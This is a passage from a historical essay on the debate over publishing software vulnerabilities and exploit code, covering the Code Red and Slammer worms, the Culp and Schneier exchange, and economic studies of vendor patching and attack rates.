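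The exploit did far less to make customers install the patch. In July 2000 *The Register*, a technology news site, found that Safeway, IKEA and Tower Records were still running vulnerable servers. Maiffret (2000), in *Microsoft IIS security hole persists despite available patch*, mocked the article's technical errors but agreed that many sites remained open. He later said that a worm had used the same flaw in February 2001. By then eEye was becoming more cautious. When it found a flaw in the next version of Microsoft's server that year, it gave its exploit to Microsoft but did not publish it.

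### Ranum's attack and Weld Pond's answer

Marcus Ranum, chief technology officer of an intrusion detection software company, attacked full disclosure in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference on 26 July 2000. *Script Kiddiez Suck* (Ranum, 2000), the slides for the talk, mainly criticized the supply of easy tools. Ranum argued that disclosure was creating hordes of "script kiddies", attackers who download other people's programs without understanding how they work, and that they made skilled intruders hard to spot. He accepted that some hackers already knew the techniques, but said that the script kiddies had not. He also thought that people researched many of the flaws only to disclose them, for publicity or to sell products.

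He asked why security wasn't improving if full disclosure worked. He saw more break-ins every year and software at least as buggy as five years before. The question is fair, but it can't settle whether full disclosure worked. The number of machines on the Internet was growing quickly, so break-ins could multiply even if vendors were repairing each flaw faster.

Ranum also said in July that vendors were no more responsive about patches than before. By October he had softened this view. In *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), a column for ;login:, he called the evidence contradictory, noting that Microsoft had sometimes released patches quickly and citing the persistence of L0phtCrack as evidence on the other side. He thought public humiliation insulted diligent vendors and barely bothered the rest, though he conceded that in some cases vendors probably did act only when forced.

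He proposed other ways of getting flaws fixed. A researcher could tell a major newspaper that a vendor was covering up a flaw, which he thought would hurt the vendor as much as publishing an exploit. Anyone determined to release an exploit could warn users two or three weeks ahead so they could turn the software off. A testing tool could report that a program needed an upgrade without breaking into it. He wanted both the people who wrote attack tools and the vendors who knowingly sold dangerous products to be held accountable.

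A newspaper story can embarrass a vendor without the danger of publishing exploit code, but the journalist needs a reason to believe the researcher over the vendor. When Lange reported the first NT password tool in 1997, he could say that several experts had verified the code. Ranum's harmless tests don't always work. Scott Blake, an executive at a security company, wrote in SC Media early in 2002 that exploiting a flaw is sometimes the only way to test for it.

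Weld Pond, who had joined the security firm @stake by then, answered Ranum in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*. He said that vendors responded very differently to researchers who did not intend to publish than they did to him when he reported flaws for the L0pht. Microsoft and Lotus had recently prepared fixes for him in two weeks. He thought vendors had adjusted to the expectation that people would disclose flaws, so it now made sense to tell vendors first, and most researchers did.

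His comparison is the best argument in the exchange because it compares two kinds of private report, but it is still one man's impression. He didn't name the other researchers or say how serious their flaws were, and vendors may have trusted the L0pht's reports more. The comparison is also evidence for the effect of threatening to publish, which is different from publishing exploits. The L0pht no longer had to release code to get a patch, though its earlier releases presumably helped persuade vendors to take the threat seriously.

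Weld Pond conceded that disclosure could not make programmers stop repeating old mistakes and did not get most users to install patches. On script kiddies, he replied that silence would be worse, since skilled attackers could then use their private discoveries for months without anyone noticing. This was a prediction, and nobody could easily measure the attacks he feared.

### The request for documented cases

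On 29 January 2003, Paul Schmehl, a security officer at the University of Texas at Dallas, challenged the claim that vendors tended to deny a flaw until an exploit proved it. Someone had repeated the claim on Full-Disclosure, a newer mailing list with looser rules than Bugtraq. Schmehl suspected it was an urban legend and asked for one documented case.

Under his terms, the vendor had to have received a written report and answered it, if only automatically. He also required proof of the report and of the vendor's failure to release a patch within two weeks. He excluded cases in which the exploit came out with the announcement or within two weeks of it.

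yossarian (2003), in *Full Disclosure != Exploit Release*, took up the challenge the same day with cases from a Dutch security magazine he had edited. The table sets them against Schmehl's terms.

| Product | What yossarian reported | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America's online banking | It stored login details on the user's computer; reported in June 2001 and unfixed in October | In-house software; no exploit mentioned |
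| Computer Associates' InoculateIT, an e-mail scanner | The company learned in October 1999 how attachments could evade the scan; the finder went public a year later, with the flaw still unfixed | No exploit or later patch mentioned |
| Novell NetWare 5 | In October 2000 Novell denied that revealing server and user names to outsiders was a security issue | No date for the report; no exploit mentioned |
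| Lotus Notes | The program gave no warning when someone had tampered with a signed message; May 2000, unfixed in October despite several reports | No exploit mentioned |

yossarian admitted that he couldn't prove the vendors had received proper notice, partly because nobody had agreed on what that meant. He had known vendors to refuse reports from people who weren't registered users, and others to lose reports altogether. His list is decent evidence that some vendors sat on flaws for months or denied them. It includes no case in which a vendor held out against a description and gave way to an exploit, which was what Schmehl had asked for.

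The better-known cases fail Schmehl's test too. eEye published its exploit a week after telling Microsoft, the L0pht's April 1997 announcement did not mention any private report, and SCO patched without waiting for an exploit. But the test is hard to pass, because the researcher must have waited at least two weeks and then released an exploit. Many advocates of full disclosure didn't wait that long, and patient researchers were probably less inclined to publish exploits. The lack of qualifying cases therefore counts against the claim that vendors respond only to code, but it doesn't show that code had no effect.

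The Lotus case suggests that vendors did not treat all reports alike. According to yossarian, Lotus left a flaw unrepaired from May to October 2000, around the time that Weld Pond praised the company for fixing, in two weeks, the flaws he reported. The flaws may have differed in difficulty, but the contrast is what one would expect if vendors worked faster for people they expected to publish. yossarian suggested a gentler form of pressure, a public list of how well each vendor handled security flaws, which might reduce the need to release exploit code.

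## The worms of 2001 to 2003 and the case against publishing exploits

Paul Schmehl posted his request for documented cases four days after the Slammer worm spread across the Internet through Microsoft's database software. Slammer's author had worked from sample code that the person who found the flaw had published. Several worms in 2001 had already given critics of full disclosure a new argument. A worm uses each captured machine to attack others, so one person with a working exploit could reach hundreds of thousands of machines in a day, instead of breaking into them one at a time by hand.

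### Code Red

In the spring of 2001, two years after publishing an exploit for a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server, eEye found another one. The component that handled search requests, which Microsoft installed by default, did not check the length of its input, so an intruder could take over the whole machine. This time, according to PCWorld, eEye told Microsoft in May and waited until a patch was ready, on 18 June, before publishing.

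eEye's advisory to Bugtraq described a method of exploiting the flaw but included no exploit code. In *All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow*, Maiffret (2001) named the faulty component, explained what kind of input caused the overflow, and described how his colleagues had got round an obstacle to exploiting it. He promised that within a few days eEye would release a proof of concept that would only write a file to the server. eEye had also given Microsoft code that allowed remote control of the server, but said it would not publish that code.

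eEye never posted the promised program either. Ryan Russell, who worked for SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, wrote in May 2002 that eEye had changed its mind, and that it stopped releasing exploits with its advisories at that point. By then the story that eEye had published the exploit behind Code Red was, he complained, turning into an urban legend.

On 19 June, CERT/CC's *Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* (2001) urged administrators to install the patch or disconnect the component from the server as soon as possible, because technical details on how to build an exploit were already public. Installing other software might reconnect the component.

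The worm appeared on 12 July, 24 days after the patch. CAIDA, a research group in San Diego that measures Internet traffic, reconstructed its spread. The worm chose its targets with a random number generator, but every copy started the generator from the same number, so they all tried the same list of addresses and this version spread slowly. eEye's staff analyzed it through the night and named it Code Red, partly after the soft drink they drank to stay awake.

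On 19 July someone released a version that started from a different number on each machine. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, and over 2,000 a minute at its peak. The worm defaced some web pages and was programmed to flood a White House web address with traffic later in the month. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but an unpatched machine soon caught it again. Some machines caught it while their administrators were installing the patch. On 4 August another worm, CodeRedII, began to exploit the same flaw. It shared almost no code with the original, and it left a back door that let outsiders control the machine.

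The research company Computer Economics estimated that cleaning up after the Code Red worm cost $2 billion. In *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?* (2001), Richard Smith, chief technology officer of the Privacy Foundation, called that figure "total hype" but said that even a hundredth of it would be a lot of money. He thought eEye should have given the details of the flaw only to Microsoft and told the public just that it existed and where to get the patch.

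### How much eEye's advisory helped

Maiffret answered Smith on Bugtraq the same day, 10 August. He said that someone had adapted Code Red from an earlier worm, which attacked a different flaw in Microsoft's server, so its author already knew how to write such a worm, and that Code Red used none of the techniques in eEye's advisory. Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, agreed that the worm exploited the flaw in a different and more sophisticated way than the advisory described.

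These witnesses were not neutral, since Maiffret was defending his employer and Levy and Russell worked for the company that ran Bugtraq. But anyone with the advisory and a copy of the worm could check the technical claim. In PCWorld's report of his views a few weeks later, Smith did not name anything in the worm that came from eEye.

The earlier worm is weaker evidence that attackers can manage without help. Maiffret and Levy both said that nobody had published details of the flaw it used, but PCWorld identified it as one that Microsoft had patched in June 1999, apparently the same flaw for which eEye published exploit code. If PCWorld was right, the worm's author could have started from eEye's program.

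Maiffret also mentioned a programmer called hsj, who had published a working exploit for the 2001 flaw that was better than anything eEye had described. Maiffret meant this as a defence of eEye, but he did not say when hsj published the exploit. If it was before 12 July, the worm's author had a good public example to copy, and publication helped the worm even though eEye's advisory did not.

Levy accepted that the announcement of the flaw had probably triggered the worm, but he thought Microsoft's bulletin was as likely to have done so as eEye's. Tim Toole, an administrator at Sandia National Laboratories who had helped find the earlier worm, similarly told PCWorld that he thought the worm's author had a tested worm ready and was waiting for a new flaw to exploit.

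This matters for Smith's proposal because Microsoft would have published its bulletin and patch whatever eEye did. Maiffret said attackers had automated tools for comparing a patch's files with the ones they replaced, and could find the flaw from the differences. If so, withholding eEye's method would at most have delayed Code Red's author, though it would have been a bigger obstacle to someone with less skill.

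Smith also complained that eEye's analysis of the first version had let someone build the second. CAIDA found that the two versions differed only in how they seeded the random number generator, so whoever made the second had only one mistake to correct. The original author might well have noticed that mistake without eEye's analysis, from how poorly the worm spread.

### Culp's essay, claim by claim

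In October 2001 Scott Culp, the Microsoft manager who had called eEye's chief executive irresponsible two years earlier, made a general case against publishing exploits in an essay on Microsoft's website. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws without regard to how people might use them. He began by conceding that security flaws would never go away, because all software of any size contains bugs, and he thought this made it more important to handle them carefully.

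Culp's evidence was five worms from the previous year. Ramen and Lion attacked Linux machines, Sadmind attacked Sun's Solaris, and Code Red and Nimda attacked Windows. He said that all five exploited flaws with widely published step-by-step instructions, and that they used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical code. He told Lemos (2001), in *Security woes*, that people had argued about disclosure for years on the basis of theory, and that the five worms settled the question "with actual data".

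Code Red fits this description only in part. Culp was right that instructions were public, as CERT/CC had confirmed. But according to Levy and Maiffret, the worm did not use eEye's technique, and whether it used anyone else's published code depends on when hsj's exploit came out. Culp gave no details for the other four worms, such as which file names matched. Nimda, which appeared in September, also spread by e-mail and through back doors left by CodeRedII, so published exploits were only one of its routes.

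Culp's list of worms doesn't measure the effect of publishing, because he started from attacks that had happened and looked back for publications. He would also have needed to count the published exploits that nobody turned into a worm and the flaws that attackers used without any publication. Still, the copied file names, if he was right about them, are good evidence that some worm authors saved themselves work.

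Culp also disputed the benefits that advocates claimed for exploits. He said administrators needed a patch or a workaround and did not need to know how to exploit the flaw, just as people can take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Maiffret's point about testing patches is one answer. Richard Forno, a security executive who wrote a hostile reply to Culp, claimed in The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* that many administrators had used eEye's information to monitor their networks before Microsoft or CERT/CC gave them anything as useful. He also quoted the security consultant Brian Martin, who said vague advisories left administrators unable to tell whether a flaw affected them or to convince their managers that the network needed downtime.

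Culp was probably right about most administrators. A few years later, when a security company was releasing details some time after each patch, Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Microsoft security, wrote in *Three Cheers for Disclosure* (2005) that he had not seen a single reader thank the company for the details. He thought most people relied on a few specialists to turn them into something usable, such as a test for a scanner. So the details are useful, but relatively few people need them directly, and someone who found a flaw could in principle send them to the toolmakers alone. Levy objected that any group large enough to include all the toolmakers would leak, as Zardoz had.

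Culp also argued that exploits do not persuade users to patch. Vendors had released patches for the flaws long before the worms, as much as a year in some cases, yet few people had installed them. This is strong evidence against one of the advocates' usual claims, though not as strong as Culp suggested. The number of infected machines reflects how many owners had not patched, but not how many others had, or whether a published exploit had prompted them to.

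Finally, he warned that if every honest announcement led to attacks, vendors would have to "find other ways to protect their customers". He presumably meant that they would say less, since he said this would undo recent progress towards openness.

Microsoft was already withholding information about some flaws. In the interview, Lemos asked about an update for the new Windows XP that appeared to fix more flaws than Microsoft had listed. Culp confirmed that it fixed at least one flaw that Microsoft had not announced because patches for other affected products were not ready. Users of those products had neither a patch nor a warning, and the secrecy protected them only if nobody examined the XP update. According to Maiffret, attackers routinely examined such updates.

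Culp asked for voluntary restraint and said he did not want laws against publishing exploits. He wanted researchers to tell the vendor about a flaw, work with it while it prepared a patch, and then say which products the flaw affected, how much damage it could do and how users could protect themselves. He thought it better not to release testing tools that attackers could misuse. He expected worms to continue, since some worm writers were clever, but thought novices would find them harder to write.

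### Schneier's reply

Schneier replied in *Crypto-Gram* on 15 November. He did not dispute the link between the five worms and published research, and he accepted that exploits "greatly decrease Internet security" when attackers use them. But he argued that the alternative was worse, because vendors had neglected flaws while CERT/CC waited for them to act. He believed that publication had since pushed an industry that used to belittle flaws to fix them as fast as it could. He gave no figures for either period.

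Schneier's best example of secrecy came from copy protection, where the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, made it risky to publish flaws. The cryptographer Niels Ferguson had found a weakness in Intel's system for protecting digital video, but he withheld his paper for fear of prosecution. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that its system was secure, much as advocates of disclosure said vendors would. Schneier pointed out that a company thinking of buying the system could only choose whether to trust Ferguson or Intel.

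Culp had compared publishing exploits to yelling "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied that the fire was real, since the flaws existed whether or not anyone announced them. He was right about the flaws, but this doesn't answer Culp's complaint that published exploits make them easier for others to attack.

Schneier conceded that disclosure should have limits. He thought researchers should warn the vendor, say they would publish in a few weeks, and keep to that date. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control, and he agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He was also tired of companies that published flaws to sell their own products.

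Culp and Schneier agreed that complex software would always have flaws, that vendors should hear about a flaw before the public, and that nobody should hand ready-made attack tools to novices. Culp also told Lemos that vendors, including Microsoft, had to write better software, which Schneier had been saying for years. But Schneier wanted researchers to be free to publish demonstration code, while Culp opposed publishing any instructions for exploiting a flaw.

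They also differed over what should happen when a vendor is slow. Under Culp's procedure, the public learns of a flaw when the patch is complete, but he did not say what a researcher should do if the vendor never completes one. Schneier noted that Culp's essay contained no promise to fix reported flaws promptly, and he favored a fixed date for publication.

Schneier's line between demonstration code and an easy-to-use exploit was hard to apply. He admitted this, noting that L0phtCrack had begun as a hacker's tool and that its owners now sold it to administrators. Following his rules also did not always prevent a worm. One appeared even though eEye had given Microsoft notice, waited for the patch and published no exploit. The next large worm came from code much closer to Schneier's line.

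### Slammer

David Litchfield, a British researcher, had founded the company NGSSoftware with his brother Mark and two colleagues. In May 2002 a bank in Frankfurt hired the company to attack its database servers, which ran Microsoft's SQL Server. In his 2010 account, *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield describes sending a server very short messages, seeing it crash, and working out that a certain kind of message caused a buffer overflow that was "trivial to exploit". He wrote an exploit, sent a copy to Microsoft and used it to take over the bank's servers.

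By Litchfield's account, Microsoft responded quickly. He asked whether he could talk about the flaws at the Black Hat conference that summer, and Microsoft agreed because it expected to have a patch by then. Microsoft released the patch in July. In August he demonstrated his code at the conference and warned that the next big worm could exploit the flaw if people did not install the patch. This was close to the procedure that both Culp and Schneier recommended, except that Litchfield also published working code.

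Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. Code Red had infected more machines in total, but Slammer spread about a hundred times faster than Code Red, whose infections had taken 37 minutes to double.

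Slammer spread so fast because it was small. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer before it could send a copy of itself. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected server sent copies as fast as its network connection allowed. Within about three minutes, the worm was scanning more than 55 million addresses a second. Many network operators began to block it within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

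The worm did all its damage by overloading networks with traffic, and it did not destroy or steal data. The overload led to cancelled flights and disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines. In Bellevue, Washington, the worm knocked out the emergency telephone service's data-entry terminals, and the operators went back to pen and paper.

On 29 January Litchfield wrote on Bugtraq that the worm's author had plainly used his code as a template. Parts of the worm matched it, with the same memory addresses and the same padding in the same place. Litchfield's program opened a remote command line, which the worm did not do. He thought the worm's author knew how to write such exploits and that the template had saved "around 20 or so minutes".

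Litchfield had a reason to prefer a low estimate, but the other evidence fits it. The flaw was easy to exploit, and the worm appeared about six months after he published his code, so its release had not set off an immediate attack. Moore and colleagues thought the worm author's programming was decent but not remarkable, and found two mistakes in how the worm generated random numbers. A programmer of that skill could probably have written the worm without Litchfield's template, though the 20-minute estimate covers only the writing. Litchfield had also told a conference audience that the flaw was suitable for a worm, and that hint may have been more useful than the code.

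Withholding exploit code mostly hinders script kiddies, but a worm needs only one capable author. To prevent a worm, withholding code would have to stop every skilled person who might want to write one. So the worms Culp cited were a rather poor illustration of his best argument, which was about novices.

### Litchfield's change of view

Litchfield's opinion changed several times in a week. On the morning of 29 January, *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post* (Smith, 2003) quoted that day's paper, in which Litchfield said he would "probably no longer publish such code". In his Bugtraq post a few hours later, he was undecided. He said the good of publishing code normally far outweighed the bad, but Slammer might be an exception. He worried that the next worm could take down an emergency service and kill someone, and he didn't want to feel that he had contributed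 to that.

The next day he told Fisher (2003), in *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions*, that he would probably decide case by case and publish after a grace period. More than 100 people had replied to his post, all wanting him to continue. They were readers of a list devoted to full disclosure, so their replies did not show what database owners in general wanted.

By 5 February Litchfield had decided to go on publishing, and he sent his reasons to Leyden, who reported them in *Slammer* (2003). If a researcher keeps a flaw entirely secret, nobody else might ever find it, but if someone does, there is no patch and the result could be mayhem. The researcher therefore has to tell the vendor, and the patch then reveals the flaw. Litchfield thought that thousands of people could find it there within minutes, so he concluded, much as Strickland had in 1994, that withholding the details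 mostly handicapped defenders.

He added that demonstrations taught programmers and persuaded executives. Seven of the people who replied to him had used proof-of-concept code to get a bigger security budget. That is a small number, but there is little other direct evidence that exploit code led system owners to act.

After Slammer and much criticism, NGSSoftware began to wait three months after a vendor's patch before publishing details. NGSSoftware (2004) applied the rule to a set of flaws in Oracle's database to give administrators time to test and install the patches, and promised full details on "the 31st of November", a date that does not exist. Cooper, who questioned who needed such details, applauded the delay.

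### Pressure before the patch, danger after it

Microsoft already had a patch when eEye described the Code Red flaw and when Litchfield showed his code at Black Hat, so neither publication could have made it produce one sooner. The worms are therefore evidence about the danger to people who have not installed an existing patch, but weak evidence about whether publication forces vendors to write one. Schneier's history of neglected flaws concerns the period before a patch exists, when the vendor decides how fast to work, so he could be right about that period and Culp about the months after a patch.

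In November 2001, according to Forno in The Register, Marc Slemko published a way to get at the personal and financial data of people who used Passport, Microsoft's system for logging in to many websites with one account. Microsoft immediately shut the service down until it had a workaround. The case shows the pressure that publication puts on a vendor, separate from the problem of getting customers to install a repair. Microsoft ran Passport on its own machines, so its repair protected every user at once. When software runs on customers' machines, the vendor's repair begins a second period of danger that can last for years. In 2010, Litchfield noted that Slammer was still circulating.

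The length of that second period depends on how quickly customers install patches, and they were slow. Litchfield guessed, from testing clients' networks, that 9 out of 10 SQL Servers lacked the patch before Slammer and only 1 in 10 lacked it just afterwards. If that is roughly right, it supports Culp's point that publishing exploits does little to make people patch, since one weekend of attacks got far more customers to patch than six months of public exploit code had. Litchfield wanted proper data on whether people had patched because a patch existed, because Microsoft had called it critical or because of his paper, but nobody seems to have collected it.

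Attackers exploited flaws faster than customers patched them. Robert Graham, a security specialist whom Maiffret quoted in August 2001, warned that customers would have two weeks to patch a million systems after the next flaw in Microsoft's web server. He said someone might write the worm first and add the exploit later, as Toole thought had happened with Code Red.

As a compromise, NGSSoftware tried using the threat of publication to get a patch, then withholding the details for three months while customers installed it. That delay would not have stopped Slammer. Microsoft released the patch in July 2002, so the details would have come out in October, and the worm arrived in late January, when by Litchfield's estimate most servers were still vulnerable. The rule also assumes that attackers wait for the details. In September 2003 Maiffret pointed out that the finders of the Windows flaw behind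 the Blaster worm had released no details, yet an exploit and a worm had followed. He argued that without details, administrators could not check their own networks or make sure that the vendor had fixed the flaw properly.

In 2005 Litchfield told eWeek (*Security Firm May Stay Mum*) that the arguments for publishing details had lost force while the threat from organised crime had grown, and that anyone who had not learned about buffer overflows by now never would. His company, NGSSoftware, was considering telling only the vendor and publishing nothing, even after the patch. That would have removed whatever help its details gave to attackers, but vendors would also have known that the company would never publish.

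## What economists measured, 2004 to 2015

If security researchers had stopped publishing, as Litchfield's company considered doing in 2005, vendors would have had to decide whether to fix flaws that posed no risk of public embarrassment. Economists had just begun to study how vendors make that decision. Over the next decade, researchers, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University, measured how fast vendors released patches, how the stock market reacted to flaws and how often attackers exploited them. Their figures are better evidence than the anecdotes practitioners had traded since 1994, but they cover only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed.

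### Why a vendor might leave a flaw alone

Schneier made an economic case for publishing vulnerabilities in a 2007 essay that called full disclosure "a damned good idea". He argued that vulnerabilities are largely an externality for a software company, meaning that most of the cost falls on its users. A smart vendor therefore treats a flaw more as a public-relations problem than as a software problem, and users who want a patch have to make the public-relations problem worse.

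The externality would matter less if customers could punish a careless vendor by buying from a careful one. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained that they usually can't, because they can't tell which software is secure. He drew on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't.

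Here is the same argument for software, with invented numbers. A secure program is worth $100 to a customer and costs the vendor $90 per customer to produce. An insecure one is worth $60 and costs $50. If customers can't tell them apart and half the programs on sale are secure, they will pay $80 at most. The secure vendor loses $10 on every sale, so it leaves the market or spends less on security. Soon only insecure programs are left, even though some customers would have paid for a secure one.

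Publishing flaws gives buyers some of the information they lack, but the number of published flaws is a crude guide to a product's security. A product that many researchers examine will have more published flaws than an equally insecure one that nobody examines.

Anderson also had some evidence that companies are more careful when they bear the losses. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud.

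### The vendor's choice in numbers

The numbers in this example are also invented. Repairing a flaw would cost the vendor $2 million. The chance that attackers use the flaw is 0.2, and an attack would do $50 million of harm, of which the vendor would bear 5%. The expected harm is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million, so the repair is well worth making. But the vendor's expected loss is 5% of that, or $0.5 million, so the vendor doesn't repair the flaw.

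Now suppose the flaw becomes public, and the bad publicity will cost the vendor $3 million unless it repairs the flaw. Doing nothing would cost it $3.5 million in total, so it pays for the repair.

In general, let *c* be the cost of the repair, *q* the chance of an attack, *H* the harm an attack would do, *b* the vendor's share of that harm, and *r* the loss from bad publicity that a repair would avoid. The vendor repairs the flaw when

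*c* < *q* × *b* × *H* + *r*.

Users as a group want the repair whenever *c* is less than *q* × *H*. In the example, the vendor doesn't repair a secret flaw if the repair would cost between $0.5 million and $10 million, although users would be better off with the repair.

Bad publicity gives the vendor a reason to repair a flaw only to the extent that the repair would avoid that publicity. If the first headlines do $2 million of the damage whatever the vendor does next, the vendor saves only $1.5 million by repairing the flaw, so it still does nothing. A threat to publish can therefore work better than publication, because a vendor that repairs the flaw in time avoids most of the embarrassment. Schneier similarly wrote that the threat was almost as good as publishing, provided that researchers were really prepared to publish.

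| Case | Loss that a repair would avoid | Cost of the repair | Does the vendor repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret flaw | $0.5 million | $2 million | No |
| Public flaw, and a repair avoids all the bad publicity | $3.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Public flaw, and a repair avoids a third of it | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
| Secret flaw with a cheaper repair | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | Yes |

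The last row is close to what David LeBlanc, who worked on security at Microsoft, described in *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits*, his reply to Schneier. He estimated that a vendor spent tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to write, test and distribute a fix. At those costs, a vendor would fix the flaw in the example even if nobody else knew about it. It would still not fix a flaw a tenth as dangerous, because its own expected loss would be $50,000.

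Schneier had claimed that vendors routinely patched their software only because of full disclosure. LeBlanc said this was false, because Microsoft fixed flaws that no outsider knew about, and even code that looked as if it might contain one. He said it also found far more flaws itself than outsiders reported. He also pointed to the programmers of OpenBSD, a free version of Unix, who fixed every bug they found.

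LeBlanc was defending his employer, and outsiders couldn't check what he said about it. But he also described publishing a flaw himself before the vendor had a fix, because the vendor had told him that buffer overflows weren't exploitable on Windows. He thought that some vendors might once have needed full disclosure but that times had changed. Schneier would answer that they had changed because researchers published flaws, and neither man had data that could show whether publication caused the change.

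### What bad publicity cost

Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, tried to measure what a published flaw costs a vendor. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the movement of the overall market. On average, a vendor's shares lost about 0.6% when newspapers or sources such as CERT/CC reported a flaw in its products. That came to about $0.86 billion of market value per announcement, so very large companies must have weighed heavily in the sample.

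The shares fell further if the vendor had no patch ready on the day of disclosure. This difference matters more than the average fall because it suggests that patching promptly avoided some of the loss, as *r* in the model requires. Still, a fall of 0.6% is within the ordinary daily movement of most shares, so a manager might well not notice it. The study doesn't show that vendors changed their behaviour because of it.

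### How fast vendors patched

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested whether vendors patch vulnerabilities sooner after public disclosure. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), they combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate the chance that a vendor would release a patch on a given day if it had not already done so. Disclosure raised that chance almost two and a half times.

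*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), an earlier version, put the increase at about the same level, 137%. It also estimated that disclosing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code secret.

This is the best statistical evidence for the second of the four propositions, that publication speeds up repair. It doesn't bear on the third, that vendors need to see working code, because the economists compared disclosed flaws with undisclosed ones, not descriptions with exploits. They also found that vendors fixed flaws faster when CERT/CC had handled them, and suggested that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis. If so, CERT/CC, which Bugtraq's founders had given up on, was itself speeding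 up repairs by then.

The study's main weakness is that flaws were not chosen at random for public disclosure. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted part of the study's released data, covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than flaws reported only to the vendor. The blog's explanation is that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed those first.

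The finding that publication speeds up patches therefore depends on how well the statistics adjust for severity and other differences. The blog's attempt to do this doesn't help much, because its model explained only about 15% of the variation. Its conclusion that vendors took 35% longer to patch privately reported flaws also seems to rest on reading the main coefficient backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient normally means a faster patch. Nobody ran the randomized experiment that Spafford sketched in 1994.

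### Attacks on decoy machines

The effect of disclosure depends on both how quickly vendors respond and how much publication helps attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured the help to attackers in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006). They used honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, so their owners can assume that any traffic reaching them is suspect.

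The researchers had records from 14 honeypots for nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and used known attack signatures to count the attempts to exploit each one. Attackers tried only 44 of the 328. At any time, a flaw could be secret (not yet public), published without a patch, or patched.

The economists compared these stages in several ways and got different results. The figures in the table are changes in attacks per machine per day.

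| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw | Patching a secret flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes from one period to the next | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Regression allowing for fixed differences between flaws | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Regression also allowing for time since publication and patch | Up, then declining | About −31 | Up, then declining |

Publishing a secret flaw increases attacks under all three methods. A patch for a flaw that is already public reduces attacks under two of the methods and increases them under one. The third method's estimate of 31 fewer attacks a day is hard to take literally, since the machines averaged less than one attack a day on each published flaw.

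The +0.74 estimate is also fragile. It averages eight comparisons, and nearly all of it comes from the first three, which date from the winter of 2002 to 2003. Each of those three has a standard error about as large as the effect, and the effect in the other five is close to zero. The study supports the view that publication attracts attackers, but its estimate of how many is unreliable.

When a vendor published a flaw together with its patch, the first attack came 16 days later on average, compared with 40 days for a flaw published without a patch. Arora and colleagues took this as a sign that patches help attackers write exploits, as Strickland and Litchfield had said from experience.

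Honeypots recorded attacks in 37 of the 214 cases in which a flaw was still secret during an observation period, or 17%. The rate was 8% for published flaws and 3% for patched ones. Some of the attacks recorded on secret flaws may be errors, since an attack signature can match traffic aimed at a similar, older flaw. If most are real, attackers knew about a fair number of flaws before the public did.

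### Attacks before and after disclosure

Honeypots rarely attract attackers with a secret exploit and a particular victim in mind. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for such attacks on real computers. Both worked at the antivirus company Symantec and used its records of programs downloaded on 11 million machines whose owners had agreed to share the data.

They worked backwards from flaws that had become public. For each flaw, they found the malicious files that Symantec had linked to it and searched the records for the first time each file had appeared on anyone's machine. If a file was in circulation before the flaw was disclosed, somebody had been exploiting the flaw while it was secret, which is called a zero-day attack.

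"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) found 18 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The early attacks on 11 of them had not been known. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days, with a median of about eight months. Most hit only a few machines.

This supports the claim that secrecy doesn't keep flaws from criminals, and it probably understates the problem, because the method misses malicious files that Symantec never identified and attacks on flaws that nobody has disclosed. The result also shows that a flaw's public history reveals little about who knew of it, since 11 of these 18 would have looked like flaws known only to honest people.

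The same study has the most striking evidence against publication. After the flaws became public, the number of attacks using them rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting them rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. Disclosure let anybody use flaws that a few people had been using against a few victims.

Bilge and Dumitras describe earlier work by Stefan Frei, who found that 94% of the exploits in three public archives appeared within 30 days of disclosure. Many of those were proofs of concept that criminals may never have used. But of the flaws that Symantec's data showed attackers exploiting on users' machines, 42% were also exploited within 30 days of disclosure.

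### Full disclosure compared with limited disclosure

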